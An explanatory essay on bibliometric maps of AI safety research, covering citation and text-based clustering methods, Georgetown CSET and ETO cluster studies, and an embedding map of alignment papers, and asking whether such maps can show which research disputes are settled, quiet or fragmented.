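# Bibliometric maps of AI safety research and what they reveal about disputes

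## What is a map of research, and when is a dispute settled, quiet or fragmented?

A bibliometric map is a picture or grouping of research papers computed from publication data, such as who cites whom, who writes with whom, or which texts resemble one another. According to Petrovich's encyclopedia entry *Science mapping*, the American information scientist Henry Small drew an early map in 1977 from citations to papers on collagen. Free software now lets non-experts make their own.

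Analysts have since applied the technique to AI safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offers a workable definition of the field, which covers approaches meant to make AI systems behave as intended and cause no unintended harm, even as developers make them more capable and autonomous. *Exploring clusters of research in three areas of AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the term "AI safety" has come to mean mainly technical research, as opposed to legal work. CSET maintains a map of the whole scientific literature and has used it to study AI safety. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with finding out what people want from a system and keeping the system from pursuing other goals.

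AI safety researchers disagree about a lot, and it matters in practice which disputes are settled. A funder who thinks a question has been answered will stop paying for experiments on it, and a developer may build the answer into a product. Both make a serious mistake if the argument stopped only because the people having it moved on to other topics. Nobody can read all the research to check, which is much of the appeal of a map. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* adds that differences between a computed map and the experts' own overviews can help funding agencies find neglected areas.

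### How a map is made

The mapmaker first chooses a corpus, the set of papers to map. This takes judgement for AI safety, because the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading repositories, according to *How we define AI safety tools* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public data project. ETO staff wrote their own definition, then refined it over several rounds in which CSET staff used it to mark articles as safety research or not. Any such definition will miss some relevant papers and include some irrelevant ones. If it misses one camp's papers, readers won't see that camp on the map or be able to tell from the map that it is missing.

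The next step is to define the link, the relation that joins two papers. Three common kinds of link use citations. Suppose paper A proposes a test for lying in language models, paper B criticises the test and cites A, and paper C surveys the topic and cites both. Direct citation joins two papers when one cites the other, so it joins all three pairs. Bibliographic coupling joins papers that cite the same work, so it joins B and C, which both cite A. Co-citation joins papers that a third paper cites together, so it joins A and B, which C cites.

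Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019), in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, give the exact definitions. Let c(i, j) equal 1 if paper i cites paper j, and 0 if it does not. The strength of the link between papers i and j is then:

- direct citation: the larger of c(i, j) and c(j, i), which is always 0 or 1
- bibliographic coupling: the sum of c(i, k) × c(j, k) over all papers k, which is the number of references the two share
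- co-citation: the sum of c(k, i) × c(k, j) over all papers k, which is the number of papers that cite both

A direct citation is the clearest sign that one author knew of another's work. But a paper with no citations to or from the rest of the corpus can't be placed properly on the map. Van Eck and Waltman (2017) mapped 111,616 astronomy papers in *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer*, and 9,788 of them were not assigned to a cluster because they lay outside the main connected network. The problem is worse for maps that cover a short period, as a map of a young field like AI safety must.

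Bibliographic coupling can place a paper on a map the day it appears, because its reference list is already complete. But it measures shared reading, and two groups may cite the same famous papers without knowing of each other. Co-citation depends on which papers later authors cite together, so it suits older papers. It excludes recent papers that nobody has cited yet, as Xie and Waltman (2023) point out in *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping*.

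Co-authorship links trace working relationships. They usually join people, and the strength of a link is the number of papers two authors have written together. Petrovich warns that these links miss laboratory technicians who were not listed as authors and count honorary authors who did none of the work. They also miss colleagues who read each other's work closely but never write together.

Papers can also be linked by text similarity, which doesn't require citations. The older method counts shared words in titles and abstracts. A newer one turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content lie close together. Both methods can show that two papers share a subject or vocabulary, but not whether either author has heard of the other. Van Eck and Waltman prefer citations partly because the same word can mean different things in different fields. Biologists,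 for example, use "alignment" to mean matching up DNA sequences.

The choice of link changes the map. In cardiovascular research, Xie and Waltman found only a few cases in which more than a third of a text topic's papers belonged to the same citation cluster, or more than a third of a citation cluster's papers belonged to the same text topic. According to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, CSET's earlier map relied on citations alone, and some of its groups held articles on very different subjects because one cited another. The current version uses both citations and text similarity.

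Once the papers are linked, an algorithm sorts them into research clusters, groups whose members have stronger links to each other than to the rest. In CSET's citation-only version, papers in a cluster cited one another more than they cited papers in other clusters. The mapmaker then labels the clusters, which doesn't change which papers they contain. Van Eck and Waltman picked characteristic terms from the titles. For the roughly 91,000 clusters in ETO's *Documentation*, a language model writes a title and summary from each cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of ten core papers.

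When a map is drawn, the distances in it can be misleading. Four papers can each be equally far from the other three, like the corners of a triangular pyramid with equal edges, but no flat drawing can keep all those distances equal. In Petrovich's version of this example, one point ends up near the middle, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that it is closer to the others than they are to one another.

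### How an algorithm scores a grouping

Network scientists call the search for clusters community detection. The general idea, as Šubelj, van Eck and Waltman (2015), in *Clustering Scientific Publications Based on Citation Relations*, put it, is that papers in the same cluster should have relatively strong connections and papers in different clusters only weak ones. Turning this into a calculation takes a score for any proposed grouping, and the best-known score is modularity. It compares the links inside each group with the number that chance would put there. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, write it as a sum over groups. With a resolution parameter added, the formula is:

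Q = Σ [ L/m − γ (K/2m)² ]

Q is the modularity, and Σ means adding up the bracket for every group. m is the number of links in the whole network, and L is the number of links with both ends in the group. K is the sum of the degrees of the group's papers, where a paper's degree is its number of links. γ (gamma) is the resolution parameter, and setting it to 1 gives the classic version.

L/m is the share of all links that fall inside the group, and the squared term is the share expected by chance. Each of the m links has two ends, so the network has 2m ends, and K of them belong to the group. Suppose every link were cut in half and the ends were rejoined at random. A given end of a new link would belong to the group with probability K/2m, and both ends would belong to it with probability of about (K/2m)². This randomised network, in which each paper keeps its number of links, is modularity's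 null model.

In a map of six papers, suppose papers 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another, as are papers 4, 5 and 6, and a single link joins papers 3 and 4, for a total of 7 links. Each group of three has 3 links inside it, and its papers have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, so K is 7. With γ at 1, each group contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, so Q is about 0.36.

Now add a second joining link, from paper 2 to paper 5. There are 8 links, L is still 3 for each triangle, and K has risen to 8. Each triangle contributes 3/8 − (8/16)² = 0.125, so Q = 0.25. Nothing inside the triangles has changed, yet one more citation across the gap has cut the score by 30 per cent. (The citation may be a compliment or an attack. The arithmetic is the same.)

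The resolution parameter, γ, controls how finely the papers are divided. In the 7-link network with γ at 1, the two triangles score higher than a single group of all six papers, which scores exactly 0. With γ at 0.2, the single group scores higher, at 0.80 against about 0.76 for the triangles. With γ at 3, the triangles score −0.64, while a grouping that puts papers 3 and 4 each on their own scores −0.48. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) explains that higher values give more groups. Using a close relative of modularity, van Eck and Waltman got 22 clusters from their astronomy network at one setting and 434 at another. They hold that no value is best in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose.

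Modularity also favours clusters of a certain scale. Fortunato and Hric describe a ring of 16 tight groups, each with four fully linked members and one link to each neighbouring group. The natural division into 16 clusters scores about 0.795, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs, to make 8 clusters, scores about 0.804. Maximising modularity can therefore merge a small school of thought with a neighbouring one purely because of how the score is calculated.

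A large network has too many possible groupings to try them all, so programs search for a good one. The popular Louvain algorithm starts with each paper alone and moves papers one at a time into whichever group raises the score most. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. Traag and colleagues showed that Louvain can produce groups whose parts have no link to each other inside the group. In their tests, this happened in up to 16 per cent of groups. Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, guarantees connected groups, and ETO uses it for the current CSET map.

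### Four states of a dispute

A map of research sorts papers, but a dispute is about a proposition that one side affirms and the other denies. *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), a chapter in a book on scientific controversies, points out that the "closure" of a dispute can mean either its final resolution or an ending that stops short of resolution or truth. For example, suppose that for some years one group of researchers claims that the test in paper A reliably detects when a language model is lying, and another group disputes this.

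The dispute is settled if most of those competent to judge now accept one answer and build on it. Say five laboratories try the test on new models, it fails in all five, its inventors concede, and later papers take the failure for granted and look for something better. (Settled is not the same as true. A competent majority can be wrong.)

A dispute is quiet if researchers publish little on the question but have not accepted an answer. For example, the number of papers might fall from twenty a year to one because a grant runs out and the company that made the only suitable model withdraws it. If asked in private, the researchers would still be split as they were before.

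A dispute is fragmented if the sides keep working on the question but rarely respond to each other's work. The defenders present improved versions of the test at machine-learning conferences while the critics present new failures at security conferences, and neither side answers the other's results.

Groups may also work apart through a division of labour, with each studying a different question. For example, one team asks whether language models lie, while another asks whether warehouse robots stop when a person steps in front of them. The teams seldom cite each other, but they have no dispute because neither asserts anything that the other denies. On a map, they could look just as separate as the defenders and the critics.

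It is not always easy to tell a division of labour from a fragmented dispute, since two groups may believe that they study different things and still hold views that cannot both be true. In a doctoral thesis in the philosophy of science, Ross (2025) asks when different approaches to the same phenomena become conflicts that researchers need to resolve. Pluralists attribute the objectivity and success of science to its many approaches, while Ross attributes them to the striving for truth and the friction between approaches. If Ross is right, fragmentation damages a field because it removes the friction between rival approaches.

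### Why one cluster may hold both sides

The usual links tend to group opponents together. A critic normally has to cite the work under attack, and, as Petrovich notes, standard mapping gives every citation the same value, including negative ones. Van Eck and Waltman's technique also ignores which of two papers cites the other. If, in the first triangle, paper 1 defends the test, paper 2 rejects it, and paper 3 replies to both, the triangle still has three internal links and contributes as much to Q as it would if all three papers agreed.

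Other links are little better at separating opponents. Surveys that cover both sides add co-citations between them. Opponents often share references because they argue over the same earlier results. An abstract reporting that a test works uses nearly the same words as one reporting that it fails. Co-authorship probably separates opponents best, since people seldom write papers with those they think are mistaken, but it also separates people who simply don't know each other.

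A dispute can also spread over several clusters. Van Eck and Waltman's method assigns each paper to exactly one cluster based on all its links, so a paper that takes a position on three propositions still appears in only one place. To learn which papers affirm or deny a proposition, someone has to read them, or at least the sentences in which they cite each other.

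## What did Georgetown's citation clusters show about AI safety research?

In February 2022, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of CSET published the results of a search for AI safety research on the centre's map of scientific literature. In most earlier accounts of the field, experts listed the problems that safety researchers ought to solve. Toner and Acharya wanted to see where people were doing the work and what other research was near it on the map. They used a version of the map based only on citations, which CSET replaced in August 2021, so their cluster numbers refer to that older version unless stated otherwise.

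### From keywords to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research is meant to keep systems that usually work well from failing under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability research is meant to help people understand a model's inner workings. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from human behaviour or feedback, so nobody has to specify it in advance. Toner and Acharya took these categories from documents by the AI company DeepMind and the funder Open Philanthropy, and they don't claim that the categories cover all of AI safety.

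Toner and Acharya drew up keywords for each kind from those two documents, a 2018 literature review and the papers that all three cited. The ten robustness entries include "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "graceful degradation". Interpretability has only three: "transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab". The nine reward learning entries include common robotics terms, such as "imitation learning", and terms from the alignment literature, such as "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) and "wireheading" (a system's tampering with its own reward signal). The last three entries are general: "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "AI alignment". They left out "distributional shift", a standard name for the gap between training conditions and real use, because researchers throughout machine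 learning use it.

Next they listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of the papers contained a keyword and at least 50 per cent were about AI. They set the 5 per cent bar low because papers join a cluster through citations, so a few that use the expected words can lead to many more on the same subject that use other words. They also searched with Chinese translations of the keywords and found no further clusters.

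A low bar also lets in a lot of rubbish. Toner and Acharya read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers from each cluster, choosing the most cited, the most connected to the rest of the cluster, and any reviews. They dropped 29 clusters at this stage, on subjects such as spelling correction, visual navigation and electronic health records. ("Error correction" was one of the robustness keywords, which may account for the spelling.)

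For the remaining 13 clusters, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers and judged whether each was relevant. They chose sample sizes to give a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, which takes at most about 96 papers per cluster. Then they discarded every cluster in which fewer than 40 per cent of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

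| Cluster | Main subject | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robustness** | | | |
| #3735 | Making and defending against adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| #48621 | Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| #83739 | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| **Interpretability** | | | |
| #9891 | Many techniques for interpreting models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
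| #17893 | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| **Reward learning** | | | |
| #5424 | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| #24156 | Inferring goals from behaviour, learning from feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% |
| #78510 | Ways for people to teach and train robots | 435 | 62% |

Multiplying each cluster's size by its share gives about 12,700 relevant papers, or 84 per cent of the total. The same calculation for the five discarded clusters gives only about 530, so the 40 per cent rule excluded few relevant papers. Most of the missed papers are probably outside the 42 clusters, where nobody sampled. Toner and Acharya give the example of a paper on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Such a paper might sit in a cluster about deep reinforcement learning in general.

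The brief and its appendix give different relevance estimates for two clusters. The brief puts #24156 at 81 per cent and #78510 at 62, while the appendix puts them at 56 and 59. The 3-point difference for #78510 is well within the margin of error, but the 25-point difference for #24156 exceeds it, and the brief does not explain why. Both clusters clear the 40 per cent bar on either estimate, so the list of eight stands. However, #24156 is the cluster whose description best fits reward learning, and the lower figures would cut the estimated number of relevant reward-learning papers from about 2,900 to about 2,550.

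### One compact subject and two loose ones

Toner and Acharya judged robustness the clearest and most cohesive of their three categories. Most of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. The largest cluster holds 72 per cent of the robustness papers and deals almost exclusively with adversarial examples. The other two clusters also contain some work on them.

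Robustness research forms a cohesive group that a citation algorithm can easily find, partly because the subject is young and has an agreed starting point. The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. That year, Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it completely; their network mistook a school bus for an ostrich. A 2015 paper by two of the same researchers and a new collaborator described the problem in more detail and offered an explanation. These two papers became the most cited in the group, which began to grow rapidly around 2017.

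Toner and Acharya also suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. A large, tight cluster is consistent with that possibility too.

Deciding which clusters counted as interpretability research took more judgement. One shortlisted cluster was mainly about language processing. Some of its papers examined how neural networks represent language, which helps people understand the networks, while others only tried to improve the systems' performance. Toner and Acharya found the two kinds hard to separate, tentatively estimated that 16 per cent of the papers were relevant, and left the cluster out. They also left out a cluster on "disentanglement", or training models whose internal variables correspond to real-world concepts. Such models are usually easier to interpret, but the researchers often have other aims.

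Reward learning fitted worst, since all three of its clusters belong to the wider study of human-robot interaction. The most-cited work in them is a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya included learning from demonstrations but called the decision borderline, because much of the research did not seem to be moving towards richer accounts of what people want. They knew of individual researchers who worked on reward learning because they worried about AI systems with badly specified goals, but much of the work in the clusters was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

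American researchers led in all three categories. The European Union came a close second in interpretability, perhaps because its 2016 privacy law prompted a debate about a legal right to explanations. China's output grew quickly in robustness. In a later summary of the brief, Acharya asks whether Chinese researchers think about these areas in the same terms as Western researchers, and where their views diverge, questions that counts of papers can't answer.

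### Where the alignment papers went

"Corrigibility", "wireheading" and "AI alignment" were all on the keyword list, yet none of the 13 shortlisted clusters was about alignment as such. A cluster could qualify on any keyword, so one full of robotics papers on imitation learning would pass the 5 per cent test even if it contained nothing on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. As a result, the search for reward learning returned robotics research. The corpus may well have included work on corrigibility, but there was too little of it, or it was too scattered, to define a cluster.

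More general writing on AI risk appeared in another cluster, #54141, which Toner and Acharya came across while exploring the map and described in an appendix. They estimated that 41 per cent of its 1,268 papers were relevant, just enough to pass their relevance threshold, but the cluster had already been excluded because CSET's classifier counted fewer than half its papers as being about AI. They call it a grab bag of philosophical work on AI risk and superintelligence, a little technical safety research, papers on the philosophy of intelligence, studies of public opinion on AI, and futurism.

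Its four most-cited works show how mixed the cluster is. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. Next is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), in which AI researchers tried to turn philosophical worries into technical problems for their colleagues to work on. The others are *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Toner and Acharya suspect that many authors cite Moravec's book only for his remark that abstract thought is easy for computers and movement is hard. Those authors may have no view on AI risk, but their citations still help hold the cluster together.

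Someone who wanted to follow an argument about the dangers of advanced AI would therefore start with roughly 520 relevant papers mixed in with about 750 others. Many of AI safety's best-known disagreements were grouped together in this set.

### Can clusters of this size isolate a dispute?

If the imaginary dispute over a test for lying in language models produced twenty papers a year for five years, those 100 papers would make up about 8 per cent of a cluster the size of #54141 and about 2 per cent of one the size of #3735. A random sample of 96 papers from the larger cluster would include about two of them on average. Even in the smallest of the eight clusters, with 435 papers, they would make up less than a quarter.

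Smaller clusters would not necessarily help either. According to ETO's documentation, the clustering program for the current version of the map deletes any cluster with fewer than 50 articles and moves each article to the remaining cluster it is most strongly connected to. A dispute with only 40 papers therefore cannot have its own cluster. The clusters that remain generally have hundreds of articles.

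A single large dispute could fill a cluster, which would probably hold both sides because critics cite the work they attack. The adversarial-examples cluster contains papers on both attacks and defences, so a researcher who announces that a defence works and another who breaks it the next month are in the same cluster. When Toner and Acharya call robustness cohesive, they mean that its papers share a subject, though the researchers might agree about very little.

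Interpretability research, by contrast, split into two clusters. Researchers in one try many techniques for understanding neural networks, while those in the other extract explicit decision rules from them. The split could reflect a dispute over what it takes to understand a model, in which neither side answers the other. It could equally reflect a division of labour, or older and newer researchers citing the papers they read early in their careers. The clusters' sizes and relevance figures fit all three explanations. Distinguishing between them would require counting the citations between the two clusters and reading the passages where those citations appear.

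### Concentrated and scattered words

Other CSET researchers soon searched for much of the same research with different keywords. Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, took 13 terms from guidance on AI risk by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The terms include safety, robustness, interpretability, fairness, privacy and accountability. Of the AI papers from 2010 to 2021, 322,209 (14 per cent) had at least one of these terms in the title or abstract.

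Many of these papers had nothing to do with trustworthy AI. A search for "safety", for example, brings in papers on using AI to check whether cyclists are wearing helmets. Toney and Probasco therefore used the keyword papers only to find relevant clusters, and identified 18 in which at least 25 per cent of the papers contained one of the terms. They then read the titles of the core papers in each cluster and judged all of those papers relevant to trustworthy AI, including those with none of the terms in the title.

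Six of the 18 clusters are about attacks on AI systems, and three of those focus on fooling systems that recognise faces or irises. Four of the 18 are about privacy, including one on federated learning, a way of training a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Others cover gender bias in language processing, algorithmic fairness, the security of robots and the watermarking of neural networks.

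Four of the 18 are the newer map's closest matches for clusters that Toner and Acharya had picked: all three robustness clusters and the larger of the two on interpretability. Two quite different word lists led to the same places, which is decent evidence that these groups are more than a by-product of the search terms. A fifth is odder. It concerns ways to explain the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents, and its closest match in the old map is a cluster that Toner and Acharya had rejected because they could see no theme in it. (It included papers on negotiation and English classes.)

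None of the 18 clusters corresponds to the reward-learning clusters or to the mixed cluster on AI risk. The NIST terms describe qualities a buyer or regulator would want in a product, and none refers to whether a system has the right goal. A policymaker who took the 18 clusters for a map of AI safety could conclude that hardly anyone studies alignment.

Toney and Probasco then asked how widely each term had spread. Across about 166,000 clusters, they counted those that held at least one AI paper with the term:

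| Term | Clusters with the term | Share of all clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 | 9.1% |
| Safety | 9,120 | 5.5% |
| Robustness | 8,758 | 5.3% |
| Bias | 7,334 | 4.4% |
| Security | 6,882 | 4.1% |
| Interpretability | 4,070 | 2.5% |
| Trust | 3,823 | 2.3% |
| Privacy | 2,620 | 1.6% |
| Transparency | 1,867 | 1.1% |
| Explainability | 1,802 | 1.1% |
| Resilience | 1,188 | 0.7% |
| Fairness | 958 | 0.6% |
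| Accountability | 608 | 0.4% |

They interpret reliability, safety and robustness as general standards that researchers across AI apply to their own systems, and terms like explainability and fairness as specific areas of research. This is plausible, but the counts only weakly support it. One paper is enough to add a cluster to a term's count, so a common term will reach more clusters than a rare one even if both spread in the same way. The three most scattered terms are also the three most common in the keyword papers. A null model would help by assigning each term's papers to clusters at random and comparing the number of clusters they reach with the real figure.

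Robustness was the most cohesive category in the 2022 study but one of the most scattered terms in the 2023 study, because the studies measured different things. In 2022, Toner and Acharya searched for phrases like "adversarial example", which a particular group of researchers uses. The word "robustness" is used much more widely, and an engineer who tests a crop-disease detector in poor light may well use it. Research on adversarial examples is cohesive, but it is only part of the work on robustness.

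A dispute is harder to find when the papers about it are scattered across clusters. If researchers disagree about whether a certain kind of model is reliable enough for hospitals, their papers may be in clusters about radiology, statistics and medical records, with no cluster for the disagreement itself. Papers that use the same word may also be addressing different questions. In an earlier keyword study, CSET found researchers evenly divided between using "bias" for a technical component of an algorithm and using it for unfair discrimination, so two papers on reducing bias could reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other.

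Toney and Probasco also looked at citations between clusters, which bear more directly on fragmentation. Their chart has a row for each of the 18 clusters and a line between two of them for any year in which their keyword papers made more than four citations from one cluster to the other. They suggest using the density of these lines to identify clusters with strong connections. Two clusters with no line between them year after year might be camps that ignore each other, and would be worth a closer look. But the cut-off is the same for clusters of every size, and five citations indicate a much stronger connection between two small clusters than between two with thousands of papers each.

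The ten papers cited most by work in the 18 clusters all come from three of those clusters, on adversarial attacks, explainable AI and federated learning. Size partly explains this, because the ranking counts citations from a paper's own cluster and these three grew quickly after about 2017.

### ETO's article counts

ETO also counts AI safety articles individually, wherever they fall on the map, and publishes the results in its Research Almanac. The newest figures cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 11,829, or 21 per cent, have an author at an American organisation, which implies a total of roughly 56,000. Earlier totals were lower. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) gave about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket*, published a year later, gave about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023.

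| Years covered | AI safety articles | With American authors | With Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | roughly 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 12% |

AI safety research has grown quickly, but so has the rest of AI research, and on rough figures safety's share has barely moved. Both earlier editions put it at about 2 per cent. The published totals give slightly more for the first edition, whose 30,000 safety articles are 2.5 per cent of the roughly 1.2 million AI articles that ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted for 2017 to 2022. For the newest period, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine and says that they make up roughly 10 per cent of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, of which the 56,000 on safety would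 be 2.8 per cent. Toner and Acharya's estimate was lower, at less than 1 per cent, because they counted only the papers in their eight clusters and compared them with the 1.9 million papers in all clusters where most papers were about AI.

The sharp fall in the American share is probably partly an artefact. In the earlier edition, 30 per cent of 45,000 articles comes to 13,500 American articles. The newest edition has only 11,829, after dropping 2018 and adding 2024. American output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, so moving the window forward a year should have raised the count. The most likely explanation is that ETO changed how it identifies authors' organisations. Within the newest edition, where this problem doesn't arise, Chinese output grew by 365 per cent, much faster than American output.

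ETO uses a machine-learning model to identify AI safety research. According to its documentation, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as AI safety research or not. They then wrote 83 rules of thumb, most of them matches for particular words, venues or dates, used the rules to label a larger set of articles automatically, and trained the model on those labels. When staff compared the model's output with human judgements, 73 per cent of the articles it had marked as safety research were correctly marked, and it had found 80 per cent of the articles that people judged to be safety research.

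The human judgements were also uncertain. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles using the same written definition of AI safety research, and the two sets of labels agreed 75 per cent of the time. The errors may partly cancel out in a total of 56,000, but they matter more to someone who wants every paper on one narrow dispute, where a handful of missing papers could be most of the papers on one side.

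ETO's definition creates a more systematic gap. It is broad enough to include bias, explainability and the testing of systems in use, but it ordinarily excludes research agendas and theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics requires. Papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future work are less likely to count, as are papers on public policy. Researchers often argue about fundamentals in these kinds of papers. For example, an essay attacking an old assumption might be left out, even though a new experiment on that assumption would probably count.

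The list of leading companies reflects this breadth. Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, is in the top ten with 93 articles, and Baidu is tenth with 76. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. ETO's corpus contains journal articles, conference papers, preprints and similar work, so it excludes research that a company releases only as a post on its own website.

The breadth of the clusters also makes it easy to misread similar totals. ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, a follow-up to Toney and Probasco's study, reported 29,858 articles from the previous five years in the 18 clusters, and noted that the Almanac then had about 30,000 AI safety articles for a similar period. But the two sets differ in what they cover. For instance, four of the 18 clusters concern privacy, while ETO's definition of AI safety leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning.

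ETO has also used clusters to pick out prominent topics, and two of its lists omit alignment. Its 2024 list of notable AI safety clusters included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* also used the older citation-only map, to find clusters that had at least 2,000 articles in five years and grew faster than 90 per cent of all clusters. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 qualified, and 21 of those were about AI. Its safety and security examples are gender bias in language models, manipulation of facial recognition, and models that leak private training data.

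Users can filter ETO's *Map of Science*, as updated on 15 October 2026, for AI safety. The filter returns any cluster in which at least 10 per cent of the past five years' articles count as safety research, so up to 90 per cent of those articles may be about other subjects. ETO's documentation warns that the map is a snapshot and does not record how research areas branch or merge. New articles are added to existing clusters, which ETO last drew in December 2025. If a group of alignment researchers had stopped citing its colleagues in the spring of 2026, the map would still place the group's new papers in the old clusters.

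## What do maps built from the text of alignment papers show?

Many alignment researchers publish outside the journals and conferences that citation maps cover best. Much of their work appears on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical posts and discussion, where hyperlinks often replace formal references. A map based on wording can place a forum post next to a conference paper even if neither cites anything. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made such a map in *Researching Alignment Research*, deriving the clusters from the texts instead of choosing topics first.

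### Counts by preset topic

Earlier quantitative work on the field started from chosen topics. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, searched three databases for eleven topics, among them interpretability, fairness, value alignment and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system). They adjusted each query until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were relevant. They found that output had grown strongly since 2015 and that interpretability contributed most to the growth. Interruptibility and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, attracted far fewer papers.

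A search like this finds only topics that someone thought to look for and could describe in keywords. Juric and colleagues gave up on verifiability because they could not find a query that returned clean results. They also pointed out that a lot of interesting work appeared only in blogs and their comments, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its research. A low count for interruptibility could therefore mean that few people were working on it, or that those who were weren't publishing papers.

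### How a text becomes a point on the map

Kirchner and colleagues analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a server where researchers share papers without waiting for a journal. Forum posts made up three quarters of the texts. For the papers, they started with a bibliography from early 2020 and added items from other bibliographies or on their own judgement. They used strict criteria to limit the number of irrelevant papers.

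A language model called SPECTER then turned the title and abstract of each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. These work like map coordinates, but a person can't say what any single number stands for.

Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020) trained SPECTER on the citation graph, the record of which papers cite which, so that it would give related papers similar embeddings. Kirchner and colleagues gave the model only text, but its training on citations had shaped which words it treats as related. Agreement between a SPECTER map and a citation map of the same field is therefore weaker evidence for each map than it would be if the two methods were independent.

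Kirchner and colleagues then mapped the texts with UMAP, a program that finds each text's nearest neighbours among the 768-number embeddings and arranges all the texts on a flat surface so that neighbours stay close together. They set the number of neighbours at 250, nearly 9 per cent of the collection. A setting that high captures the broad layout better than fine detail, so a dispute involving twenty papers would be unlikely to stand out.

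A method called k-means sorted the texts into clusters. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the texts. Each text joins its nearest centre, each centre moves to the average position of its texts, and these two steps repeat until the clusters stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the texts and their centres.

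The team used the elbow method to choose k, the number of clusters. More clusters always allow a smaller total squared distance between the texts and their cluster centres, until every text has its own cluster, so k can't be chosen by finding the smallest total. The elbow method picks the point where the total stops falling steeply. Suppose six texts lie along a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13. With one cluster, centred on 7, the squared distances add up to 154. With two clusters, centred on 2 and 12, they add up to 4. A third cluster lowers the total only to 2.5, and a fourth to 1, so the method picks two. Kirchner and colleagues drew the curve for their own texts and chose five.

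Real curves often bend more gently than this one. K-means also returns however many clusters the analyst requests, even when the texts have no gaps between them. The forum posts and papers in the UMAP picture did form a continuum, though the five clusters occupied distinct regions of it.

The published sizes of the five clusters add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of texts from the two sources. Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference. The counts by source come from *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), the team's description of its released data, and are for 4 June 2022. The analysis used forum posts as they stood on 21 March, so it ought to have included fewer texts. Perhaps the team removed duplicates before the release, or clustered texts from a third source. The extra texts make up about 11 per cent of those clustered, probably too few to change the division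 into five but enough to matter for claims about a small group.

### The five clusters

To name each cluster, the team skimmed articles in it and considered what its most prolific authors usually worked on. They called these descriptions putative, and a supplementary figure in the paper uses different labels.

| Label | Subject |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, typically trained by reinforcement learning |
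| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork for current and future alignment research |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output without acting on the world |
| AI governance | The political, economic, military and ethical sides of the transition to advanced AI |
| Value alignment | Finding out what people prefer and keeping systems from acting against it |

Their standard example of a tool was the large language model. Many AI agents now run on language models, so a mapmaker today would have trouble separating the first cluster from the third.

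The five clusters had very different leading authors, except for Stuart Armstrong, who published prolifically in all of them. The clusters also differed in age. Older texts sat in one corner of the map and newer ones toward the opposite corner, and the foundations cluster held most of the field's early influential work. Most of the texts in the foundations cluster were forum posts. It also had the most unequal authorship, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every author wrote the same number of articles and approaches 1 if one author wrote nearly all of them.

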